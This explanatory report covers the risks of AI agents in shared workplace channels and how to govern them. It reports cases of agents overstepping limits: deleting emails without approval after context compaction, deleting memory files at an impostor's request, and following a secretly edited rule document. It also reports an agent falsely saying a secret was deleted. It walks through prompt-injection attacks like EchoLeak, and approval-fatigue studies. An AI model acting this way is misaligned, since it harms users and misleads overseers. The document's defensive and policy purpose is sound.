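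In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on Yue's case. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an older open model, to suggest emails to delete but to delete nothing until told. In one session, the compaction summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam email. A scripted message then prompted the agent to continue, and it deleted ten emails.

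| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the user restating the rule | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule (37%). In 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails even after the user repeated the rule, perhaps because the summary already described the task as deletion.

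In broader tests, the summarizing methods kept an average of 17% of such rules, and more in short conversations. In one set of agent sessions, about 90% of the rules survived in conversations of 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the share fell as conversations grew towards 100,000. A successful trial on a small inbox is therefore weak evidence about a large one, even if both trigger compaction.

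Wang, Zhang and colleagues got much better results by having a model copy the user's rules into a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules, and models followed them in 93% to 96% of tests. However, an agent that breaks a rule about once in 20 times can still delete everything in a user's inbox.

Stronger models also lose rules when their work is summarized. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other leading models from earlier in 2026 on long programming and research jobs. One job came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as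 descriptions of what to build.

The researchers' explanation is that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, while a rule stated in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting the context earlier, and so more often, did not measurably change the quality of the work. A user who checks only the work therefore could not tell that the agent had lost a rule.

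A model can also fail to follow a rule that is still in its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that compaction deletes from rules that receive less of a model's attention as a conversation gets longer. Storing a rule in memory that the software reloads, as Claude Tag does with a channel's notes, helps protect it from deletion, but it is still a standing instruction that can lose the model's attention. Yue's agent reportedly responded to the incident by saving a new "hard rule" in its memory, which has the same weakness.

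### Agents that took orders from strangers

Yue was her agent's only user, whereas *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that many people could contact. Six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, worked on two servers of the chat program Discord. Each had an owner, an email account and an isolated virtual machine where it could run commands, and could rewrite its own instructions.

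Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. They described eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which the attacks failed or the agents behaved better than expected. Because the researchers were looking for faults, their results don't show how often faults occur. People started most of the agents' actions, because the agents rarely took initiative and their scheduled runs often failed. The study therefore provides more evidence about whom agents obey than about when they choose to act.

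| What a non-owner wanted | When an agent refused | When an agent complied |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Jarvis wouldn't give out a Social Security number | Jarvis sent the full email containing the number, along with bank and medical details |
| The owner's authority | Ash spotted a false display name in a channel where it had already dealt with the impostor | Ash accepted the same name in a new private channel and deleted its memory and instruction files |
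| A file moved | Doug refused | Mira moved it |
| Hidden control over an agent | An agent rejected fake administrator commands in more than 14 variations | Ash followed rules in an outside document that a researcher could edit |

The private data in these emails belonged to a fictional owner, but Jarvis still mishandled it. The agent recognized a request for the number as sensitive but didn't apply the same caution to the email that contained it. Ash made a similar mistake when a researcher claimed to be running out of time. It supplied a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and later the contents of nine.

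The agent Ash asked for confirmation before resetting its email program, but this didn't prevent harm because it asked a researcher who wasn't its owner. The researcher had emailed Ash a secret and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed the reset, and the researcher confirmed it twice. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and the owner had to set up the email system again. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

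A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a set of rules for the chat server and save a link to them in its memory. The researcher later changed the rules without Ash noticing. When reminded to check them, Ash followed the new version, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted, which gave the researcher a possible way to control that agent too.

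Ash could also be pressured when it apologized. After it named several researchers in a public post without their consent, one of them rejected every remedy it offered until it agreed to leave the server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept answering because it had no way to mute itself. It remained on the server after its owner said it could.

The agents also behaved well in some difficult situations. Jarvis refused to alter stored email records, although it had access to them and a researcher argued at length that it should. Another agent refused to forge the sender of an email. After Doug and Mira handled the file request differently, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was testing what the agents would reveal, and Mira agreed to be more careful and asked their owner for guidance. One agent's refusal was poor evidence of what the other would do, even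 though both ran on the same model.

A correct refusal could still rest on bad reasoning. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that someone had stolen the owner's Discord account. Both rejected the claim, but they then asked that same Discord account to confirm that everything was fine, even though the thief would have answered them if the warning had been true.

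Shapira and colleagues caution that a failed attack doesn't prove an agent is safe. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner of the agent Ash before one of them succeeded by using a new private channel.

### Whom should an agent in a shared channel obey?

Shapira and colleagues argue that their agents lacked a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom they serve, whom their actions affect and what they owe to each. Without one, an agent tends to satisfy whoever writes most recently, urgently or forcefully. The agents' instructions named an owner, but an agent couldn't reliably tell whether a message came from that person.

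A shared channel makes this harder because it may have no single owner. Tenable notes that Claude Tag responds to any channel member, so behavior the study counted as obeying a stranger is normal use of the product.

The Cloud Security Alliance points out that giving an agent its own identity shows which agent acted, but not who gave permission, whom the agent was working for or who is entitled to the result.

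Suppose Priya asks an agent in a channel to prepare a price list for a supplier. Devon then tells it to send the list, and Lena, a contractor, tells it to stop. If the agent obeys the latest message, the outcome depends on who types last. If it obeys only Priya, nobody can correct it while she is on holiday. If it obeys the most senior person, it has to infer seniority, which Team Agent did badly when it tagged a vice president in engineering bugs.

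These orders seem to need different rules. It makes sense to let anyone in the channel pause the work, because a needless pause usually does little harm and a member can restart it. Only Priya, or someone she names, should be able to change the task. The list should go outside the company only if the person approving it has the right to share prices. Software should check that right against the person's account, since a display name is easy to copy.

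Letting anyone pause an agent means one persistent person can stop it from helping everyone else, as happened with Ash. A pause should therefore be visible to the channel, and the person who imposes it shouldn't be able to make it permanent.

These rules also assume that someone made a request. When an agent starts work on its own, the safest rule is to let it reveal only what everyone in the channel is already allowed to see. This could make the agent much less useful in a channel that includes a contractor with limited access, but the alternative is to let the model guess who should learn what.

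### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In 2025, the security company Aim Security discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. The flaw, called EchoLeak, let an outsider obtain company data by sending an email. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to click a link or even read the message.

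EchoLeak combined prompt injection with two of Copilot's abilities that are useful on their own, reading private company data and triggering requests to an outside server. An email contained text that Copilot wrongly treated as an instruction, so Copilot looked up other data and included it in a request to that server.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known attacks on customers. The title of *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" refers to the product, since the only known attack was the researchers' demonstration.

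The repair didn't end attacks of this type. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three similar flaws that researchers disclosed in early December. In each attack, when an employee asked Copilot for something legitimate, Copilot retrieved an unopened malicious email along with other material. Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November.

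*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented ReLeak under a headline about a campaign to steal data from victims, but AIAIAI.FYI reports that the researchers knew of no real attacks and that Microsoft had patched all three flaws before the disclosure.

Prompt injection is hard to eliminate because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Shapira and colleagues therefore consider it a structural feature of these systems rather than a bug that developers can fix. Training does make models much better at resisting it, as the more than 14 rejected attempts in their study suggest.

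Constant reading increases the remaining risk because users no longer choose what the agent sees. Someone who pastes a document into a chatbot has chosen that document and may notice if it looks strange. An employee who asks Copilot a question chooses when it searches, but software selects which emails it retrieves. When an agent reads a channel continuously, whoever posts a message there decides both what the agent reads and when.

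The more injections an agent reads, the more likely it is that one will succeed. Suppose an agent resists 99% of injections, and an attacker gets 100 different ones into a channel. If the agent reads them all and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If employees choose what the agent reads and show it only two of those messages, the chance is about 2%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one message will often resist similar ones, but an attacker can keep changing the message.

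Two tests of Claude Tag show that an agent can resist injected instructions and still be triggered unintentionally. Pluto Security tried to inject instructions through Slack messages, reports in a code repository and other routes, and Claude refused every time. But CPO Magazine's *Tego AI Finds Claude Tag Slack Integration Can Trigger Unauthorized Enterprise Actions* (2026), a company announcement from July, reported that Claude responded to the plain text "@Claude" in a message even when nobody had used Slack's mention function. A bot that copied outside text containing "@Claude" into a channel could therefore start a run by accident.

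These findings are compatible, because Claude could refuse every suspicious instruction and still answer an ordinary-looking request that no colleague had made. Tego's test also predates many of Anthropic's changes to the product, so a company would need to repeat it on the current version.

### Which enforced controls would have broken each chain

| Case | Would have interrupted it | Would not have |
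|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum post | No permission to post, or an approval gate before posting | A mention-only setting, or read-only access to the exposed systems |
| Yue's inbox | Read-only access to email, or an approval gate on every deletion | A filter on outgoing network traffic |
| Ash and the impostor | Software that checks the sender's account before a privileged command | An isolated machine |
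| Ash and the edited rules | A block on loading instructions that people other than the owner can edit | A check on the sender's account |
| EchoLeak and ReLeak | A working block on requests to unapproved servers | An approval gate that covers only emails and posts |

At Meta, removing the agent's permission to post would have been more reliable than requiring the engineer to approve its posts, because the engineer might have approved the bad answer. Neither measure would have stopped the engineer from copying the advice into the forum by hand. A mandatory review of the second employee's change could have caught the error wherever the advice came from.

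Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed only read access to her email. With read-only access, it couldn't have deleted anything even if it lost her instruction. Requiring her approval would also have worked, provided that the software blocked each deletion until she approved it and didn't rely on the model to ask. A stop button that ended the program from her phone would have limited the damage but not prevented the first deletions.

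In *Agents of Chaos*, isolated machines kept the agents away from the researchers' own computers but couldn't protect the email and memory that each agent needed for its work. Checking the sender's Discord account ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, would have exposed the person posing as the owner. The same check would not have revealed the edits to the rules that the agent Ash read through a link in its own memory.

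The important step in EchoLeak was the outgoing request, which nobody had to approve because Copilot wasn't sending an email or posting a message in the usual sense. A company's own firewall may not detect such a request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, since repaired, in which data could leave directly from the provider's servers.

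Enforced controls can also fail. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the environment where Copilot runs code, but according to AIAIAI.FYI, the block didn't stop ReLeak. Restricting which emails and files Copilot can open wouldn't have fixed the block, but it would have left less data for an attacker to take.

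## What the law and official guidance ask of employers

Suppose Priya and Devon's company has an office in Munich and adds an agent to its software team's channels there. The agent reads every message, keeps notes and joins in when it judges this useful. One morning, without being asked, it posts that Devon's code reviews have been taking four days and that Lena, who usually replies within hours, could take some of them.

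EU data-protection law governs what the agent reads and stores. German labour law gives staff representatives a say in whether the company may introduce the agent. The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on the agent's purpose. None of these laws has a separate rule for agents that start work unprompted.

### What the agent may read and remember

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company handles information about identifiable people, which includes much of what colleagues write to each other. The company must specify a purpose before it collects the data, and "helping the team" is too vague. Answering questions about a release is a different purpose from commenting on how fast an employee works. If the employee wrote messages to coordinate with colleagues, the company would have to justify using them to assess that employee.

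A discretionary trigger makes this harder, because the agent decides what to do with a message only after reading it. The company therefore has to decide in advance which uses to prohibit, and comments on individuals are an obvious candidate.

It also needs a legal basis. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a German employers' association, points to the basis for processing that is necessary for the employment relationship. The German provision for this has been in doubt since 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice questioned a nearly identical one in the state of Hesse. A company can also rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of its staff. On either basis, the agent's reading has to be necessary. If an agent that reads only the messages that mention it would give the team most of the benefit, the company will struggle to show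 that the agent must read everything. If Priya writes that she is at home with a migraine, the agent has read health data, for which the GDPR sets stricter conditions.

Consent is usually a weak legal basis for processing employees' data, although it looks simpler than the alternatives. It must be freely given, and employees may worry about the consequences of refusing. For this reason, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers consent problematic for most data processing at work. German law allows it in some cases, for example where the employee gains an advantage.

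Consent is also impractical in a shared channel. Devon could withdraw his at any time, and the agent would then have to ignore his messages, including any that colleagues quote.

A company must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Germany's data-protection authorities list AI that evaluates personal aspects of people among the cases that need one, so the Munich office should expect to do one. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. For this agent, it should cover what the agent might post by itself as well as the tasks people plan to give it. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the company must consult the regulator before the processing starts.

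The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but the company must delete personal data once it no longer needs them. The agent may hold the same information in several places. A copy of Devon's Slack message may remain in the transcript of the agent's session after he deletes the original, and the agent may also have saved a note that he is slow at reviews. If the reviews took four days because Devon was covering for a sick colleague, the agent might still treat him as slow a year later because of that note.

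Devon can ask for a copy of the data about him, and the company normally has a month to answer. He can have a wrong note corrected and, in some circumstances, deleted. Searching the agent's memory for his name may not find everything, since a note about "the payments reviewer" also identifies him. A company should check before launch that it can find and delete one person's data.

Some of these rules may change. According to Freshfields (2026), the EU is still negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

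### When a works council has to agree

German employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts have long applied this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Südwesttextil therefore reads the rule as covering every AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible.

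The Munich agent easily meets that test. It reads what staff write, remembers it, and could tell a manager which of them have been slow. The company would need the council's agreement even if it promised never to ask for that information or instructed the agent not to comment on people.

Südwesttextil reports that the Hamburg labour court found no right of co-determination where employees used ChatGPT through private accounts. This exception doesn't help the Munich company, because it runs the agent in its own workspace and may be able to read the transcripts.

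Lawyers differ in how cautiously they describe the works council's rights. According to Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026), the employer's first step is to assess early "whether and to what extent" the council must be involved. Südwesttextil's account treats co-determination as the normal result, which leaves employers less to assess. The difference matters more for a tool that checks spelling than for an agent that reads whole channels.

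The AI Act gives works councils no further rights, according to CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*. CMS expects negotiations to centre on section 87(1) no. 6 and on section 95, which concerns guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. Section 95 could apply if the company used the agent's notes when deciding which engineers to transfer.

If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation board decides, and the employer has to wait for its decision. The two sides usually record the result in a works agreement, which could name the channels the agent reads, bar comments on individuals and limit who sees the transcripts. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, covers labour law, data protection and the AI Act as background for such an agreement. However, the Court of Justice confirmed in December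 2024 that an agreement can't permit what the GDPR forbids.

A vendor change like Microsoft's July update to Teams, or one of Claude Tag's auto-join patterns, could introduce an agent in Munich before the works council has agreed to it. The works agreement should therefore also cover what happens when a vendor changes a default.

### Summarizing a thread and evaluating a worker

The AI Act places extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems intended to decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The classification also applies when the workers are self-employed, so the duties protect Lena as well as Devon.

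The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give the most detailed official interpretation of the Act. They would not be binding even in final form, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Applied to the Munich agent, they suggest the following.

| What the agent is meant to do | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
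|---|---|---|
| Summarize a thread about a release | No | It doesn't assess anyone |
| Tell Devon privately that a review has been waiting four days | Probably not | Only the worker sees it, and it supports his work |
| Post that remark in the channel | Probably | Other people in the company see it |
| Send Devon's manager a monthly list of late reviews | Yes | It monitors performance |
| Give reviews to whoever usually replies fastest | Yes | It allocates work by individual behaviour |
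| Give reviews to whoever has marked themselves as free | No | Availability is an objective criterion |

The Commission's draft would exempt a system that supports workers by flagging problems, but only if it tells the worker and nobody else in the organization, and isn't designed to push people to produce more. An agent that posts in shared channels can easily fail the first condition, even if the same message would meet it when sent privately. The draft doesn't address an agent that sends its message privately but leaves a transcript that a manager could read.

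Requiring a person to approve each comment wouldn't change the classification, because in the Commission's view human involvement has no effect on what a system is for. Splitting the work between agents wouldn't change it either. If one agent summarizes threads and another uses the summaries to rate engineers, the Commission would assess them as a single system.

Some systems on the high-risk list are exempt from the extra duties because they do only narrow or preparatory work. The Commission's example is a tool that takes the attendance records employees have entered and compiles them into monthly reports, without scoring or flagging anyone. This exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. An agent meant to comment on how quickly Devon reviews code would be profiling him. Freshfields notes that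 a system that its provider has assessed as not high-risk must still appear in an EU database, which could help a buyer check a vendor's claim.

The Act refers to systems that "monitor and evaluate" workers, so an employer could argue that it does not cover an agent that only records review times, because the agent evaluates nobody. In the draft, the Commission reads the two verbs as alternatives, so either is enough if the system does it systematically. That reading is open to dispute, and so is what counts as systematic. One remark about Devon probably does not, but an agent that reads every message and comments whenever work is late might.

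The other dispute is about agents with no single purpose. A system's classification depends on what its provider, the company that develops or markets it, intends it for. Under the draft's general principles, the European Commission would treat a broadly useful product as high-risk if the provider's materials don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. On a literal reading, this could cover many general workplace agents. But the draft also says a system can't be high-risk if it isn't intended for any of the listed uses. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* describes the draft's examples as tools for jobs such as allocating work, setting pay and assessing performance. An agent bought to answer questions about releases doesn't fit that description well.

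An employer can also change an agent's classification through the instructions it gives. For example, a team lead in Munich might post a one-sentence standing instruction in a channel, which administrators might never see, telling the agent to look for slow reviewers and send a weekly list. If the vendor has excluded such uses, that instruction may change the agent's intended purpose and make the company take on the provider's legal duties, which are much heavier than a user's.

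### Duties in force now and duties from December 2027

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone several other parts of the Act, the GDPR or works-council rights.

| Rule | What it means for the Munich office | Applies from |
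|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Purpose, legal basis, impact assessment, deletion and access | May 2018 |
| Works Constitution Act | The works council's agreement before the agent starts | Already in force |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work | No inferring employees' emotions from their faces or voices | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy | Measures that help staff understand the agent | 2 February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
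| Transparency | People must know when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Human oversight, logs and notice to staff, if the agent is high-risk | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the banned practices. The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that judges tone from typed messages, as Google's Team Agent did. If the agent also joined calls and inferred from Devon's voice that he was frustrated, the ban would apply unless the purpose was medical or safety-related.

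Employers now have only a light duty on AI literacy. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The most useful thing for staff to learn about this agent is probably that it reads messages that aren't addressed to it.

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that the transparency duties did not move with the high-risk ones. Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026) reports that these duties aim to help people recognize when they are interacting with AI. The provider must build in a notice that tells them. Such a notice fits an agent that talks, but an agent that reads a channel for weeks without posting isn't obviously interacting with anybody. During those weeks, the GDPR still requires the company to tell people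 how it uses their data.

From December 2027, an employer using a high-risk agent will have to assign competent people to oversee it. The employer will also have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months, unless data-protection law requires otherwise, and inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the agent. These duties do not require a person to approve each action. The minimum period for logs can conflict with the GDPR's requirement for early deletion, so it makes sense to keep the logs separate from the agent's working memory and give each its own deletion date.

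An agent already in use before that date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. (The Commission's May draft still gives the older cut-off of 2 August 2026.) This exemption is unlikely to protect an employer for long, because a change like the August redesign of Claude Tag could well count as significant. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

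Companies that want to prepare have little official material to work from. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonized standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. That standard covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first framework specifically for agents that plan and act autonomously. The framework asks organizations to assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, set up technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. The authority updated the framework on 20 May, according to Digital Policy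 Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies to companies that deploy agents in Singapore, so the Munich office could only borrow ideas from it.

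The framework recommends defining significant checkpoints at which a person must give approval before the agent continues. That works for an email to a customer or a change to a database. But a company that chose its checkpoints by type of action would probably have let the remark about Devon through, because it was an ordinary chat message, technically no different from a useful answer.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when an agent acts unprompted. Conventus Law describes agents as acting "on behalf of users", but nobody in the channel was using the agent when it commented on Devon. The company remains accountable, but it would have to decide for itself which employee is responsible for such posts.

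In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on identity. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft plan for a project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, it concerns how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited supervision. The paper is a consultation, so it imposes no duties and doesn't yet recommend a particular arrangement to employers.

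NIST wants the project to produce a practical guide based on commercially available technology, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) schedules a session on the next steps for 10 November. Such a guide could help the Munich office prove which agent posted the remark and what it was allowed to read. It would not settle whether the agent should have been assessing Devon, which in Germany is a matter for the works council and the GDPR.

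## How a company can limit unprompted action

Suppose Priya and Devon's company has 400 employees and puts an agent in its team channels to notice problems before anyone reports them. The company writes one policy for the agent, then checks which parts the product can enforce. For each kind of action, the policy specifies which triggers may start it, who must approve it and what limit applies. The figures are starting values, which the company should change once it has its own records.

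### Sorting actions by audience and reversibility

A company can sort actions by how many people they reach and how easily someone can undo them. Both factors affect how much harm an unwanted action causes, which changes the threshold in Horvitz's rule. Undoing a change often leaves some of its effects in place.

| Action | Whom it reaches | What someone can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Nobody, until the agent uses what it read | Nothing, though the agent can start again without it |
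| React with an emoji | Everyone in the channel | The emoji, but not a colleague's decision to leave a problem to someone else |
| Reply in a thread | The people following the thread | The post, but not what people have already read |
| Message a person | One person | The message, but not the interruption |
| Edit a shared document | Everyone who relies on it | The edit, if the version history separates the agent's changes from other people's |
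| Send outside the company | Customers, suppliers or the public | Usually nothing |
| Change permissions | Everyone who gains or loses access | The permission, but not what people saw or copied |
| Delete | Everyone who needed the item | The deletion, until the recovery period ends |

The company should sort an agent's actions by their effect, not by the name of the tool used. Editing a document is an internal action unless a customer can open the document, in which case it belongs in the same category as sending information outside the company.

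A model can help sort the tools, but a person should make the final decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 classify tools from their descriptions into categories such as spending, sending and deleting. When Yan used these labels to simulate a ban on each category, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked were not. A company of this size probably connects few enough tools for a person to check each one.

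### The rules for each action

| Action | Triggers allowed | Approval | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | All four | None | Only material that every reader of the channel may open |
| React with an emoji | Direct request | None | Only to acknowledge a request to the agent |
| Reply in a thread | All four | None | Five unprompted replies per channel per day |
| Message a person | All four, if that person has opted in | None | One unprompted message per person per day, never about anyone's conduct or performance |
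| Edit a shared document | All four, but only as suggestions | The document's owner | One batch of suggestions per document per day |
| Send outside the company | Request, schedule or event; on its own judgment, the agent may only draft | A named person with the right to send it | Approved recipients only, 20 messages a day |
| Change permissions | Direct request | An administrator, who makes the change by hand | The agent has no login that can do it |
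| Delete | Direct request from the item's owner | The owner, who sees the full list | 20 items at a time, with 30 days to recover them |

The rule on emoji looks fussy, but at Google a reaction from Team Agent led colleagues to assume that somebody was already helping.

A cap on replies limits the nuisance but doesn't make the agent better at choosing which messages to answer. In a channel with 200 messages a day, the detector from the earlier example would flag about 13, and fewer than four of those would deserve a reply. If the agent posts the first five replies, one or two will be useful on average, and the cap will hold back about two more useful ones. The policy therefore has the agent send the held-back replies to one volunteer on the team, in one list at the end of the day.

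The company also caps spending, with separate budgets for requested and unprompted work if the product allows it.

### Separating speech from action

A company should control an agent's permission to speak separately from its permission to act. When the agent starts a run unprompted, the software gives it read-only logins and a tool for posting in the channel. If it notices a customer's complaint about a double charge, for example, it can reply in the thread that the records show two payments and offer to draft a refund email. If an employee accepts, the software starts a second run for that task alone, which has access to the email system but needs approval before sending anything. An instruction hidden in the complaint could still influence what the agent posts, but the run that first read the complaint cannot send email.

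### Access and memory for a mixed audience

In a channel, the agent should have access only to what every reader can open. For example, Priya can open the code, the customer records and the price list, Devon can open the code and the customer records, and Lena, a contractor, can open only the code. The agent in their channel gets only the code. If Lena could also open a design archive that Devon can't, the agent still wouldn't get it.

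Under this rule, an agent in a channel of 30 people can lose most of its usefulness there when one contractor joins. Opening a second channel for work with the contractor is usually better than making an exception.

The policy treats memory in a similar way. The agent may use a note in another channel only if everyone there could have read the conversation it came from. It can use a note from a company-wide channel anywhere inside the company, but a note from the team leads' channel only among the team leads. This rule prevents the agent from acting tactfully on something Priya told it in confidence, although some participants at Google wanted an agent to be able to do that.

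New members of a channel may read notes the agent wrote before they joined. When guests are in a channel where Claude Tag works, Anthropic advises treating the channel's instructions and notes as visible to them. The company should have an existing member review the notes before a contractor joins.

### How often people approve without checking

An approval gate protects a company only if people refuse bad requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. These high rates don't by themselves prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless.

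Many people also stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, among people who joined Claude Code after 19 September 2025, newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some had probably switched from checking each step to watching the work.

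To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing prompts with automated review.

In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group of participants approved actions one at a time, a second saw only the actions that a model had escalated, and a third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

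*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In its example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right. Eighty volunteers judged requests like this in one of four formats.

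| Study | What people saw | Bad requests they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 86% |
| Yan | Every action | 40% |
| Yan | Only actions that a model had escalated | 46% |
| Yan | Actions that their own "ask" rules sent back to them | 67% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The exact details of the action as well | 43% |
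| Hossain and colleagues | The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 24% |

The bad requests differed too much for a direct comparison between studies. Deleting a production database, for example, is worse than phoning an airport to confirm a flight, yet the phone call was one of the seven bad requests in Yan's study, and most participants approved it. But in every study, people approved a substantial share of the bad requests.

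The people who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked, when they tended to say yes. Even when a model escalated all seven of the excessive actions, people approved nearly half of them. The company's policy therefore bans an action outright wherever the company already knows the answer is no. The agent can't ask to change permissions on its own initiative, because nobody should decide that from a pop-up.

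### Asking less often and showing more

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. A company may therefore be better protected if it sends people fewer approval requests.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated 125 agent actions and a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. When that number was 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious request among dozens of routine ones. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so a company can't use it to determine how many requests are too many.

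Better requests also take longer to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with a short description and 33 seconds with the fullest format. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 50 actions a day would take almost 28 minutes, while reviewing only the six most serious would take just over three. People also approved 86% of legitimate requests with the fullest format, compared with 92% with the short description. Most of the improvement came from showing people the exact details of the action, the original instruction and the history. The summary's extra benefit was small enough to be due to chance.

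Under the policy, each request to send something outside the company shows the exact text, the recipient, the source of any attached data, and the message that prompted the draft. The reviewer can accept, edit, or refuse the draft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar choice in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a developer can ask for simple confirmation or hand the action to a person who can change its details.

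An agent can submit its document edits as one batch, so that the owner reviews them together instead of judging 30 separate changes. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its permission requests, so people seem to think harder about a whole piece of work. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety.

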